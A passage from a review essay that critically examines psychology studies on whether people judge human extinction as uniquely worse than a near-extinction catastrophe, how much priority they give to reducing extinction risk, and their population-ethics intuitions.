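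That failure depends on a cautious correction that Schubert and colleagues applied to their test. Without it, the same American counts give a p-value of about 0.04. The British and American results are also compatible with a single, moderate effect in both countries. Sterilization probably changes some people's judgments, but the British figure of 23 points may overstate the effect.

Weaker sympathy may not be why the infertility scenario changes participants' answers. If 80% of people become infertile, the other 20% still have an intact society with hospitals, farms and universities, so recovery looks far more likely than it does after 6.4 billion deaths. Universal infertility also harms the living in ways that partial infertility does not. The last generation would grow old with no younger people to look after it and might lose heart in the way Scheffler describes. A participant who pictured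 this could judge the difference between 80% and universal infertility to be the greater one out of sympathy for people alive today, which is close to the opposite of what the researchers meant to isolate. When an audience member asked about suffering, Schubert said that this version seemed to involve much less of it, but that he had not thought through all the implications.

### A reminder, or a hint

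The researchers also hypothesized that people neglect long-term consequences. Participants in the salience version read the same three outcomes as the control group, followed by a request to remember the long-term consequences for humanity, with those words in bold. The text explained that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and go on to have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. The share choosing the second difference rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States.

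Schubert and colleagues call the added sentences a "mere reminder", and in one sense they are, since anyone could have worked out from the control version that extinction leaves no future. If these few sentences change the answers of about a quarter of participants, those participants had probably not been thinking about the future when they read the question without them.

But the paragraph asks participants to consider what makes extinction special and doesn't mention the 6.4 billion people who die in the near-extinction catastrophe. Participants in experiments often try to work out what the researcher wants, and here that was easy to guess. Some may have switched because the paragraph raised a point they had missed, and others because they took it as a hint. The results would look the same in either case.

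A matching version that reminded participants to consider the victims would help to separate the two explanations. If it pushed answers towards the first difference by a similar amount, the salience result would look like ordinary suggestibility. If it had no effect, that would suggest people already had the victims in mind and were missing only the future. Schubert said in the talk that the team had not considered a version that emphasised suffering. The share choosing the second difference is already only 23%, so such a version could not lower it much, but it could show whether a reminder about the victims cancels one about the future when participants read both.

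Besides directing attention, the salience text raised the possibility of recovery, which the control version did not mention. A participant who had assumed that survivors would die out might therefore have changed their estimate of *p* without changing their values.

Even after the reminder that only extinction would leave humanity without a future, half the British participants and 61% of the Americans still judged the first 6.4 billion deaths to be the greater difference. Neglect of the long term can therefore be only part of the explanation.

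### A promised utopia

Participants in the utopia version read that, without a catastrophe, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. If a catastrophe killed 80% of people, humanity would eventually return to its original size and reach the same future. Extinction would mean that no human ever lived again and that all human knowledge and culture was gone forever.

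The version that described a good future produced the largest shift, with 77% of participants in Britain and 67% in the United States choosing the second difference. Among Oxford students, the share rose from 37% to 77%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future matters to people, since more participants chose the second difference in this version than in the salience version, which did not say how good the future would be.

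The first part of that conclusion seems sound, and it counts against the popular idea that most people think only harm to existing people matters. If they did, the prospect of a glorious future would not have changed their answers. The comparison with the salience version is harder to interpret, because the texts differ in more than how good future lives are. The utopia text also guarantees a recovery, where the salience text offers only a possible one, and it dwells on the loss of knowledge and culture. Any of these differences could account for some of the extra 27 points. In the talk, Schubert called the utopia text "a very strong manipulation" and acknowledged that a weaker version might not persuade quite as many people.

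The result is also hard to apply to Parfit's question about the real world, because participants had to accept as fact that the future would be wonderful. That is among the most disputed premises in the argument, and their answers show what they would think if it were true. The published article includes no version with a miserable future, though one might have moved answers sharply the other way.

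It is unclear what future people expect when a survey doesn't describe one. In the talk, Schubert described an earlier study in which participants expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, and he suggested that pessimism might be a key reason why they do not rate extinction as more important. The published survey of 183 Americans found a slightly positive expectation. Both results are close to "about the same", so participants may be more indifferent to the future than pessimistic about it. A long future about as good as the present would still contain an enormous number of lives, and adding them up, as longtermists usually do, would make the second difference far greater. People who expect such a future and still choose the first difference must either not add up lives this way or not think about that future at all.

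Among those who read the utopia text and answered the second question, 23% of the British and 33% of the American participants chose the first difference, even though they were told that a perfect future was certain unless everyone died. Careless answers probably explain some of these choices. The remaining participants are the best available candidates for members of the public who, like Torres's equivalence theorists, see little or no loss in extinction beyond the deaths involved.

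### Reflective participants

Schubert and colleagues also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known item, participants work out the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In both the British and the American samples, people with higher scores chose the second difference more often.

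The effect is small. The article gives an odds ratio of 1.2 in the United States and 1.6 in Britain, but the British figure is probably a misprint for 1.16, the value implied by the coefficient printed beside it. With an odds ratio of 1.16, a participant who had a 23% chance of choosing the second difference would have about a 26% chance with one more point on the test.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation may lead people towards the view that extinction is uniquely bad and intuition away from it, and they call for more research on this. Warren (2019) goes further in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, and treats the public's usual answer as a failure to get past gut feeling.

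The correlation doesn't establish that reflection leads people to judge extinction uniquely bad, because the researchers did not prompt participants to think harder and then check whether their answers changed. People who score well on the test tend to differ from others in schooling and comfort with numbers, and they may read more carefully. The researchers also calculated the correlation across all versions of the task together, so it may partly reflect careful readers paying more attention to the salience and utopia texts. And some people who have thought hard about the question, including Finneron-Burns and Torres, hold that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves.

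### People who work on the risk

The 71 existential risk mitigators gave almost the reverse of the public's answer. Without any prompting, 24 of 28 chose the second difference. Among those who read the utopia text, 35 of 37 did, which was not a significant change. Schubert and colleagues included this group partly to check the task. If people who devote themselves to preventing extinction had also chosen the first difference, it would have been hard to believe that the question measured anything important.

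The check partly works, because the question does pick up Parfit's view from people who hold it. The gap is too large to blame on the small sample, since the 95% confidence interval for 24 of 28 is about 69% to 94%. But subscribers to an effective altruism newsletter may well have met Parfit's three outcomes before, in which case some of them were recalling a familiar argument while the public met the question for the first time. The researchers suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. This is plausible, but so is the reverse, that people pick up the judgement from the community they join.

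The group was also narrow. Of the 196 people the researchers recruited, only 83 qualified as mitigators, and 12 of those failed an attention check. The remaining 71 had an average age of about 30, and 14% were women.

The mitigators answered three more questions, which compared painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, after which the population recovers and lives on for a very long time. Participants said which they would rather prevent, which of two political parties they would support if each worked against one of the two, and which risk government leaders ought to reduce. The main article does not give the answers. This comparison is worth testing with the public, because a choice between two disasters is much easier to understand than a comparison of two differences.

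### Participants who ranked the outcomes differently

The results table leaves out people who did not give the expected ranking. Schubert said in the talk that they made up about 10% and advised against reading much into their answers, since online surveys always attract some responses that are hard to understand. The shares in the published control groups are larger, at 17% in Britain, 12% in the United States and 34% among Oxford students.

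Some of the people left out for not giving the expected ranking surely misread the instructions or ranked from worst to best, but others may have meant their answers. A person could think extinction better than a catastrophe that leaves a fifth of humanity to live with grief and destruction. For this person, the second difference, between the 80% catastrophe and extinction, is negative, so extinction is not uniquely bad. Someone who believes the world is badly overpopulated might prefer the 80% catastrophe to no catastrophe and still dread extinction. Their second difference would be greater than their first, which is between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe. Leaving people out could therefore push the result in either direction. The main article reports how many people gave the expected ranking but not which other rankings people chose.

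The counts are enough to calculate worst-case bounds for the control groups. The lower bound in the table assumes that none of the excluded participants would have found extinction uniquely bad, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have.

| Control group | Took part | Gave another ranking | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 257 | 44 | 19% | 37% |
| United States | 164 | 20 | 16% | 29% |
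| Oxford students | 99 | 34 | 24% | 59% |
| Existential risk mitigators | 31 | 3 | 77% | 87% |

The British and American majorities hold even on the least favourable assumption, but the Oxford majority does not. The mitigators' answers still differ greatly from everyone else's. Carelessness seems a poor explanation for the third of Oxford students who gave an unexpected ranking when asked the plain question, because only 15 of the 97 who read the utopia version did so, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Something about the plain question led many students to order the outcomes differently, and describing a happy future made this less common. Perhaps these students took a dim view of life after a catastrophe, or of human life in general.

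### Other limits, and the lack of repeats

Participants who reached the second question had to choose which difference was greater. They couldn't say that the two were about equal, that they had no idea, or how much greater one was. The question is also hard, because participants have to compare three disasters that nobody has experienced and then compare the differences between them. The attention checks show that participants were paying attention, but not that they understood the question as the researchers did.

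The samples are another weakness. The British participants came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for money, and only 35% of them were women. The American sample was closer to an even split, though the researchers excluded 139 of the 994 people they recruited because they didn't finish or failed an attention check. Random assignment makes the comparisons between versions fairly reliable, since similar people saw each one, but it doesn't make the headline figures representative. A representative survey might easily find 15% or 30% where the British study found 23%, though the distortion would have to be much greater to turn that minority into a majority.

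Schubert and colleagues describe lay views on extinction as perhaps "relatively unstable", which seems right, given that the results ranged from 19% to 77% depending on a few sentences. But the instability applies to every version. Nobody checked whether the participants who had read the reminder still chose the second difference a month later, so there is no particular reason to treat their answers as more considered than the others.

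The same team repeated the experiment in a second country and with students, and reports that five supplementary studies support the findings. No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of the near-extinction question. Coleman and colleagues, whose team includes Caviola, asked again whether extinction would be bad, this time allowing the answer "neither good nor bad". A somewhat lower share said yes, 66% to 70% across two American samples and one Chinese sample. They left comparisons with catastrophes short of extinction to future work.

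Better data may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding from May 2025 to April 2028. Its researchers plan nationally representative surveys and experiments on both extinction and the catastrophes that might lead to it, and they describe the existing scientific literature as "scanty". The literature comparing near-extinction with extinction relies almost entirely on one team's question. Asking that question with several death tolls, an "about equal" option and a stated chance of recovery would resolve most of the doubts about it.

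## How much priority the public gives to preventing extinction

People answering Parfit's question can say that extinction is far worse than a catastrophe with survivors without giving up a hospital or a school to prevent it. But governments have to divide money, and people's views about how they should do so also depend on how likely extinction seems, whether anyone can prevent it and what else the money could buy.

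Coleman and colleagues measured most of these beliefs in three surveys and two experiments between 2022 and 2024. In the experiments, they tried to change Americans' minds about extinction. The survey results are in the table.

| | United States, 2022 | China, 2023 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 185 | 143 | 251 |
| Extinction within a century would be bad | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.1% |
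| Neither good nor bad | 24.9% | 21.0% | 27.1% |
| Good | 6.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Median estimate of its probability | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Median required likelihood | 30% | 40% | not asked |

About two thirds of each sample called extinction bad. The 2019 figure of 78% may have been higher only because that question offered no middle option.

The 2022 participants also rated possible reasons for their view. The three they endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, that allowing it would fail our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. Two of these reasons go beyond the deaths themselves, so many people seem to see a further loss in extinction even though most choose the first difference. But the researchers supplied the list, so a participant who had never thought about future generations could still rate the duty to them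 highly.

Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, and they split about evenly on whether it would be sudden or gradual. They thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they considered even a painless one bad.

### Top priority until other problems join the list

In the 2022 survey, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risks of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and ought to spend 11%. Most participants (92%) said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In 2024, participants rated governments as the most able to make a meaningful difference, at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and ordinary citizens as the least able, at 3.0.

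An earlier survey, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, found a similar gap between what people think the government does and what they want it to do. In July 2018, 395 Americans rated the government's effort from 0 (no resources) to 10 (its number one priority). The median rating was 2.5 for current effort and 6.2 for what the effort should be. A commenter on the results suspected that people would answer similarly about education or healthcare, because they want more things prioritised than is possible.

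The 2024 survey made people choose. Participants ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transportation | 5.9 |
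| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.7 |

The average does not show how sharply people disagreed about extinction. Its ranks had a standard deviation of 2.7, the largest of any issue, compared with 2.3 if ranks were spread evenly from 1 to 8. This means answers bunched towards the two ends of the list. A sizeable minority must have put extinction at or near the top, and a larger group at or near the bottom, so sixth place reflects rather few people's opinions.

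Different people answered the 2022 and 2024 questions, but the question format probably explains most of the contrast. People can easily agree that something matters enormously when they don't have to weigh it against anything else. Direct comparisons also give inconsistent results. The Americans whom Schubert and colleagues surveyed in 2019 leaned towards funding work against extinction over areas such as education and health care, the reverse of the 2024 ranking.

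The two experiments by Coleman and colleagues, run two months apart on the same online platform, show the same instability. In both, participants compared extinction with five everyday issues on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction). Without any intervention, the average was +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. The January participants had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world, while the March participants had just estimated how likely extinction was. Perhaps people give extinction more priority after thinking about the stakes and less after thinking about the odds, but the studies weren't designed to test this.

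Polls about worry are a poor measure of how much priority people give to preventing extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but someone with that concern may still want any extra money to go to hospitals. The polls do suggest that the data from 2022 to 2024 may be going out of date. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who worry about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%.

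The ranking has a more basic limit for Parfit's question because every other item on the list is an everyday problem. Without a nuclear war or pandemic that kills most people but leaves survivors, the list cannot show how people compare extinction with near-extinction. The Oregon Research Institute (ORI) plans to fill part of this gap by asking how much action people want against extinction when they also consider basic needs and less catastrophic hazards. Its researchers acknowledge that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it, and they will use focus groups and interviews as well as surveys.

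### How likely extinction would have to be

Participants' estimates do not support the explanation that extinction has a middling rank because people think it too unlikely to worry about. About three quarters of participants in each of the three surveys put the chance of extinction within a century at 1% or more. The American median was 5%, close to the 6% that 80 specialists in extinction risk gave in a forecasting study cited by Coleman and colleagues.

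The median American participant said the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, the chance they required was higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standards preventing extinction should not be the highest priority.

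However, 63% of the same 185 Americans had also agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority now. Since 71% estimated the risk to be lower than the level they said would justify that priority, at least a third must have given inconsistent answers.

A bar of 30% is also hard to derive from any calculation about lives. In a world of eight billion people, a 30% chance of extinction amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have lived later. Better healthcare or schools probably could not save that many lives, so a person who simply multiplied probability by deaths would set the bar much lower. People who set it at 30% may show scope insensitivity, or may take "very highest priority" to mean suspending everything else. They may also doubt that money would reduce the risk much. A 5% risk carries an expected toll of 400 million deaths,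 but cutting that risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save only 80,000 lives in expectation. Participants agreed that society could reduce the risk, but they were not asked by how much.

There is some reason to doubt these percentages. In the 2018 survey, 34% of participants typed zero for the chance of extinction within 50 years, and 19% typed 1%. Some of them probably meant only "very unlikely". *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also describes polls by Spencer Greenberg in which identical wording gave a median of 1% in one sample and well below a thousandth of 1% in another. The difference between the American and Chinese medians is also weak evidence, because it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10) and because Americans were asked about "the next 100 years" while Chinese participants were asked about "this century".

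In the 2018 data, people who thought extinction more likely wanted the government to give preventing it only slightly more priority, with a correlation of about 0.18. Noise in the estimates might make the link look weaker than it is. An experiment can test this more directly by changing one belief and checking whether priorities also change.

### Two attempts to change priorities

In the January 2023 experiment, Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the required likelihood by making the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They adapted a method from charity research in which donors say how much they would give to help one person, then how much they would give to help a group.

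All 1,000 participants considered a risk that would kill everyone in the world and said how likely it would have to be before reducing it became the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so a participant who weighed risks by expected deaths and answered 40% for the city should answer 0.005% for the world.

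The median required likelihood for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, a large drop but far smaller than counting deaths would imply. The share of participants whose required likelihood exceeded their own estimate of the risk fell from 75% to 63%, so by their own standards another 12% of participants had reason to put extinction first. But the average priority score rose only from 0.54 to 0.64, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.25).

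This counts against the idea that people set priorities by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be. If they did, and the extra 12% had each gone from the average score to the maximum of 3, the average would have risen by about 0.3. It rose by 0.1, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 implied by the published statistics, so a rise of 0.3 is only just excluded. A looser connection is still possible, because if each of those participants had moved up by a single point, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the observed rise. The result is also compatible with participants having lowered the second number merely to look consistent after giving the first.

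The March experiment, with 568 participants, tested whether people fail to prioritise preventing extinction because nobody has taught them how to weigh small risks of huge losses. About half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate the chance of an event, estimate the harm and multiply the two. In one example, preparing for a volcanic eruption was worth the cost because the eruption, though unlikely, could kill thousands. Participants then worked through three practice problems with feedback, and 85% got at least two right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

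The training barely changed the required likelihood, which was 20% with training and 22% without, or the average priority ratings, which were −0.69 and −0.68. But it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, perhaps because the practice problems made people more careful about what a percentage means. Because of these lower estimates, the share of participants whose required likelihood exceeded their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

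So unfamiliarity with expected value does not explain the public's priorities, unless correcting it takes more than 15 minutes of training. Priorities also did not drop when participants' estimates of the risk more than halved, which suggests that priorities do not depend strongly on perceived probability. But the training might have made participants take the stakes more seriously while making the risk look smaller, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

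Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but they leave other explanations open. Participants may already have been reasoning roughly as the training taught, or may have been unable to apply the lesson about volcanoes to extinction. They may also think that people suffering today have a stronger claim than people who might die later, a possibility the studies did not examine closely. Someone with that view could learn to multiply correctly and still put poverty first.

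### Dividing money among risks that must all be survived

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, took the value of prevention for granted and studied how people divide a fixed budget among threats. Participants played the director of an organisation dedicated to reducing existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats, with the goal of minimising the chance that any of them occurred.

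Humanity has to survive every threat, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the chance of surviving one threat is 50% and the chance of surviving another is 80%, the chance of surviving both is 40%. Raising the 50% to 60% increases the overall chance to 48%, while raising the 80% to 90% increases it only to 45%. The same ten-point improvement helps more against the more dangerous threat, because surviving the other threat matters only if humanity survives this one too. In an extreme example from Elga and colleagues, raising the chance of surviving one threat from 4% to 9% does more good than raising the chance of surviving another from 40% to 80%.

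The best division depends on a ratio, the current chance of surviving a threat divided by how much the whole budget would raise it. Elga and colleagues call this ratio "complacency". Take three threats:

- A, with a 20% chance of survival that the full budget would raise by 40 points (ratio 0.5);
- B, with a 40% chance that it would raise by 50 points (ratio 0.8);
- C, with a 60% chance that it would raise by 30 points (ratio 2).

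Money should go to the threat with the lowest ratio, and every $10 million spent on a threat raises its ratio by 0.1. The first $30 million therefore goes to A, which brings its ratio level with B's. The director then splits the remaining $70 million equally between A and B. Both ratios end at 1.15, still below C's, so C gets nothing.

| Division of the budget | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
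|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 20% | 40% | 60% | 4.8% |
| Everything on B, where money does most | 20% | 90% | 60% | 10.8% |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 57% | 70% | 13.2% |
| $65 million on A, $35 million on B | 46% | 57.5% | 60% | 15.9% |

Participants tended to divide the money into roughly equal thirds. On a measure of evenness where a perfectly equal split scores 1.10, their divisions averaged 1.03, while the optimal divisions averaged 0.83. They noticed where money would have the most effect but responded much less to how dangerous a threat was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the answers and found that participants gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it should have had, and the effect of the money about four fifths.

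The pattern held across all 2,072 participants and all three versions of the task. Describing the money's effect as a rise in the chance of survival, instead of a fall in the chance of disaster, made no difference. Telling participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival also made no difference, though it should have made the calculation easy. That version seems to have confused people, since 59% failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

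At the levels of risk people believe in, the mistake makes little difference. In a reply on an internet forum, Elga calculated that when the chances of surviving two threats are 90% and 99%, a small improvement against the more dangerous one is worth only 10% more than the same improvement against the other. If the total risk of extinction is 5%, as the median American thinks, the chance of surviving any single threat is at least 95%, and the advantage falls to about 5% at most. The experiment used survival chances as low as 1%. Its result matters more as evidence of how people reason, because participants who had accepted that the goal was to prevent extinction still gave too little weight to how likely each threat was to kill everyone.

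### Games that can end

Laboratory games test whether people understand that extinction differs from other losses because nothing can happen afterwards. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between two gambles. The safe one paid a penny half the time. The risky one paid ten pence 47.5% of the time, paid nothing 47.5% of the time, and stopped the player from earning anything more 5% of the time. Players who went "extinct" in this way kept their earlier winnings in the Keep version and forfeited them in the Lose version.

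The best strategy in the Keep version is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble until the end. Gambling in the first round earns an average of 4.25 pence more than playing safe, but it carries a 5% chance of forfeiting the remaining 99 rounds. Those rounds are worth about £1.13 to a good player, so the expected loss is about 5.6 pence. By round 57 the remaining rounds are worth only about 85 pence, so the expected loss drops just below 4.25 pence and gambling becomes the better choice. In the Lose version the best player does roughly the reverse, gambling early and growing more careful as the winnings build up.

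Players understood the difference between the two versions, gambling more as the end approached in the Keep version and less in the Lose version. Halfway through, the estimated share of risky choices was 47% in the Keep version and 10% in the Lose. Keep players were too cautious overall, since 23% lasted all 100 rounds, compared with the 10% expected under the best strategy. In the Lose version, 57% lasted, which was not reliably different from the 67% expected under the best strategy.

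People can evidently take a lost future into account when it is their own, lasts a known number of rounds and has payoffs in pence. This makes it less plausible that the public gives extinction a middling rank because people find the idea of a lost future too hard to understand. It is only weak evidence of how much they care about a future that belongs to strangers.

Players also made mistakes like those in the surveys. *Decision making under extinction risk*, a journal article on the same task, reports three experiments in which players broadly chose sensible strategies but chased their losses, showed scope insensitivity and neglected what they could have earned later. The experiments included a "near-extinction" event, but the game was about money, so the results do not show how people would compare the deaths of most of humanity with the deaths of everyone.

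In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, players could give up some of their earnings to make the next gamble safer. The chance of extinction in a round was 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and each small payment halved it. Halving a 10% risk removes five percentage points, while halving a 2.5% risk removes only 1.25, so the same payment reduces the larger risk by four times as much. Like the imaginary directors, players spread their protection too evenly. They paid too much to reduce small risks and too little to reduce large ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

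All of these players decided alone, but countries share the risk of extinction, so each can hope that others will pay to reduce it. *Stage 1 Registered Report* describes a plan to compare individuals with groups whose members can leave the cost of safety to one another. The researchers will test whether teaching people the best strategy or letting the group vote does more to keep players alive. The results would help to distinguish a failure to understand the risk from a failure to cooperate in reducing it.

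## Whether people value humanity's continuing for its own sake

In the 2022 survey by Coleman and colleagues, the strongest reasons for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and the pain of the dying. This doesn't settle why some people judge extinction to be worse than near-extinction. They may value the happiness of everyone who would have lived later, or they may value humanity's survival for its own sake, as Frick does, regardless of how many people the future holds. Answers to Parfit's question can't separate these explanations, because extinction ends both future happiness and humanity.

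### A long, narrow humanity or a short, wide one

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, separated them by keeping the total number of people and their happiness the same while changing how long humanity lasts. Participants compared futures such as these:

- one million people alive at a time for 300,000 years;
- one billion people alive at a time for 300 years.

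Both futures contain 3 × 10¹¹ years of life, or four billion lives of 75 years, with the same average happiness. Someone who cares only about total or average happiness therefore has no reason to prefer either. The participants preferred the future in which humanity has a smaller population but lasts longer, and the researchers take this as support for the idea that people want humanity to continue, over and above any concern for welfare.

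The evidence is limited. The team presented the study in June 2022 at Simon Fraser University's online conference *Social Psychology of the Future*, and no full paper seems to have followed. The abstract omits the number of participants and the strength of their preference. It also mentions a second study, on whether people find more meaning in their own lives when they know that humanity will last, but includes no results.

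Participants in the conference study may instead have chosen the long, narrow future because they preferred a less crowded world, and cared little about how long it lasted. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 402 Americans about happy civilisations that would last for millions of years. The median participant thought the ideal size was 1.5 million people, which is close to the size of the long, narrow humanity and far below a billion. Offering participants a future with a thousand people at a time for 300 million years would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they valued duration above all, they should like this future even better, but if they were avoiding crowds, they would see little benefit in going below a million.

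One result from the same experiment is weak evidence the other way. Caviola and colleagues asked another 387 people for the ideal size of a civilisation whose inhabitants were all miserable. The median answer was 100 people, although zero would have avoided all the misery. They suggest that an intrinsic preference for humanity's continued existence might explain this. This is possible, but participants may have assumed that a civilisation needs somebody in it. The instructions also didn't specify whether other humans lived elsewhere.

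Neither study involves any killing. A near-extinction catastrophe followed by recovery temporarily reduces the population, while extinction ends humanity sooner. A preference for a longer future over a larger population at any one time therefore does support judging the second difference, between near-extinction and extinction, to be greater. But in the studies, a smaller population means only that fewer people live at a time, whereas a catastrophe that kills 80% of people kills 6.4 billion. A preference between two peaceful histories can't show whether people would think a longer future outweighs those deaths.

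### More people, or better lives

People who value the future for its happy lives should think that adding a happy person improves the world, and on average people do think so. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 157 Americans imagined adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated the change on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. The average rating was 5.1 if the newcomer would be extremely happy and 3.1 if extremely unhappy, about equally far from the midpoint. On average, participants therefore did not share Narveson's view that creating happy people is neutral, or accept the asymmetry some philosophers see between happy and miserable newcomers.

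The Americans in the 2019 survey by Schubert and colleagues were closer to neutral about adding a new happy person to the world. The later study's wording may account for some of the difference, because it described a lifetime of the best bliss imaginable.

A further experiment with 369 people varied how many people already existed. Participants rated adding a blissful person to an empty world at 5.6, against 4.7 for a world of ten billion. Since extinction leaves a world without people, this might suggest that people especially want there to be somebody. Caviola and colleagues offer a simpler possible explanation, that one person sets the average happiness of an empty world but hardly changes the average of a full one. That can't explain why participants also gave a newcomer with a neutral life, who adds no happiness, a higher rating in the empty world (4.25) than in the full one (4.04).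 This slight preference for someone over no one is about as close as these experiments come to measuring whether people value existence itself.

The preference for more happy people also weakens as populations grow, and eventually reverses. When 402 participants compared happy civilisations that differed only in size, they clearly preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (an average of 5.1, where 7 was a strong preference for the larger). They only slightly preferred ten million to one million (4.3), and slightly favoured the smaller civilisation when choosing between one billion and ten billion (3.7). The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages, but some participants' comments show they worried about crowding anyway. Among the 387 who compared miserable civilisations, the preference for the smaller one grew stronger as the numbers rose.

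People sometimes prefer a small, very happy population to a much larger, less happy one. Caviola and colleagues asked 213 people to choose between 1,000 people with a happiness of 100, the highest possible, and larger populations that were less happy. Participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 to the 1,000 and were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at 70. But they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at 50, who would have 500,000 times as much total happiness. Asking participants to think hard made them more favourable to the larger populations, but ratings for the billion people at 50 still fell below the midpoint.

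If people judge the future in the same way, its average quality matters more to them than its length. For someone who goes by the average and expects later generations to be about as happy as this one, extinction does not lower the average, so the second difference is little more than the last 1.6 billion deaths. A much better future would raise the average, so losing that future would be worse. This fits the large effect of the utopia version and the finding by Schubert and colleagues that people who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

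People also tend to give suffering more weight than happiness. In another experiment, one group imagined a world in which some people constantly felt as if they were falling in love and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, this group thought about 76% of people had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed, which implies that they gave suffering about three times the weight of happiness (76 divided by 24). When the researchers made both feelings mild and told participants that they were equally intense, the average fell to 62%, a weight of 1.6. The most common answer was then 51%, which means that many participants weighed the two equally.

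One example in the paper counts people in extreme poverty as unhappy and everyone else as happy, with the caveat that neither is always true. By that measure, 60% of the world was happy in 1990, just short of the 62% that the average participant required. In 2020, it was about 91%, enough to pass even the stricter standard. Extra weight on suffering can turn a mediocre future from good to bad, but it has little effect on a good one. If nine in ten people are happy, tripling the weight on suffering lowers the value of the future by only a quarter, which is trivial next to a ratio of a million.

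### Concern that fades with time

People also seem to care less about future generations the more distant they are. *Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found a bias towards the present across five studies with 1,652 participants. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports that moral concern, sense of obligation and willingness to help all decline for more distant generations.

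People who care less about lives further in the future could give the public's usual answer to Parfit even if they counted a missing life as a full death. Suppose the population stays at eight billion and everyone lives for 80 years, so 100 million people are born each year. If concern falls by a constant share with each year of delay, the total weight of all future births is 100 million divided by that share. The table compares this total with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and from which humanity certainly recovers.

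| Fall in concern per year | Weight of the lost future, in deaths today | Second difference as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 16 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 1.8 |
| 2% | 5 billion | 1.0 |
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 0.8 |

The answer changes when the rate is about 2%. The multiples would be somewhat lower if the sum included the births that the smaller catastrophe prevents while the survivors rebuild. Psychologists have not established that concern falls by a steady percentage, so the table illustrates the mechanism rather than estimating anyone's views.

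The preference for a long, narrow humanity is also more surprising if people care less about those who live further in the future. In that future, 99.9% of the people live after the short, wide humanity would have ended. Even if concern fell by only 0.1% a year, the short, wide humanity should seem about 260 times as valuable as the long, narrow one. Perhaps participants don't discount future lives when they compare whole histories from the outside. Or perhaps they care little about any particular stranger in the year 100,000 but still want people to exist then.

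A wish to leave something behind might make people care more about whether humanity survives than about how many people do. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) report that concern for future generations goes together with altruism and with caring about how one will be remembered. Being remembered requires survivors, but a million people could remember someone as well as a billion could.

Not everyone discounts so heavily. In earlier work with the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, 23.5% of Americans scored at least 75 out of 100 on its questions about both the near and the distant future. In a series of studies, Syropoulos, Law and Young compared these high scorers with everyone else and found that the high scorers gave more moral regard to future generations, living people outside their own group, and nature. This finding does not support the criticism that longtermists neglect living people,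 but respondents to the scale never have to choose between present and future people. The researchers acknowledge that fewer might score so highly if they did.

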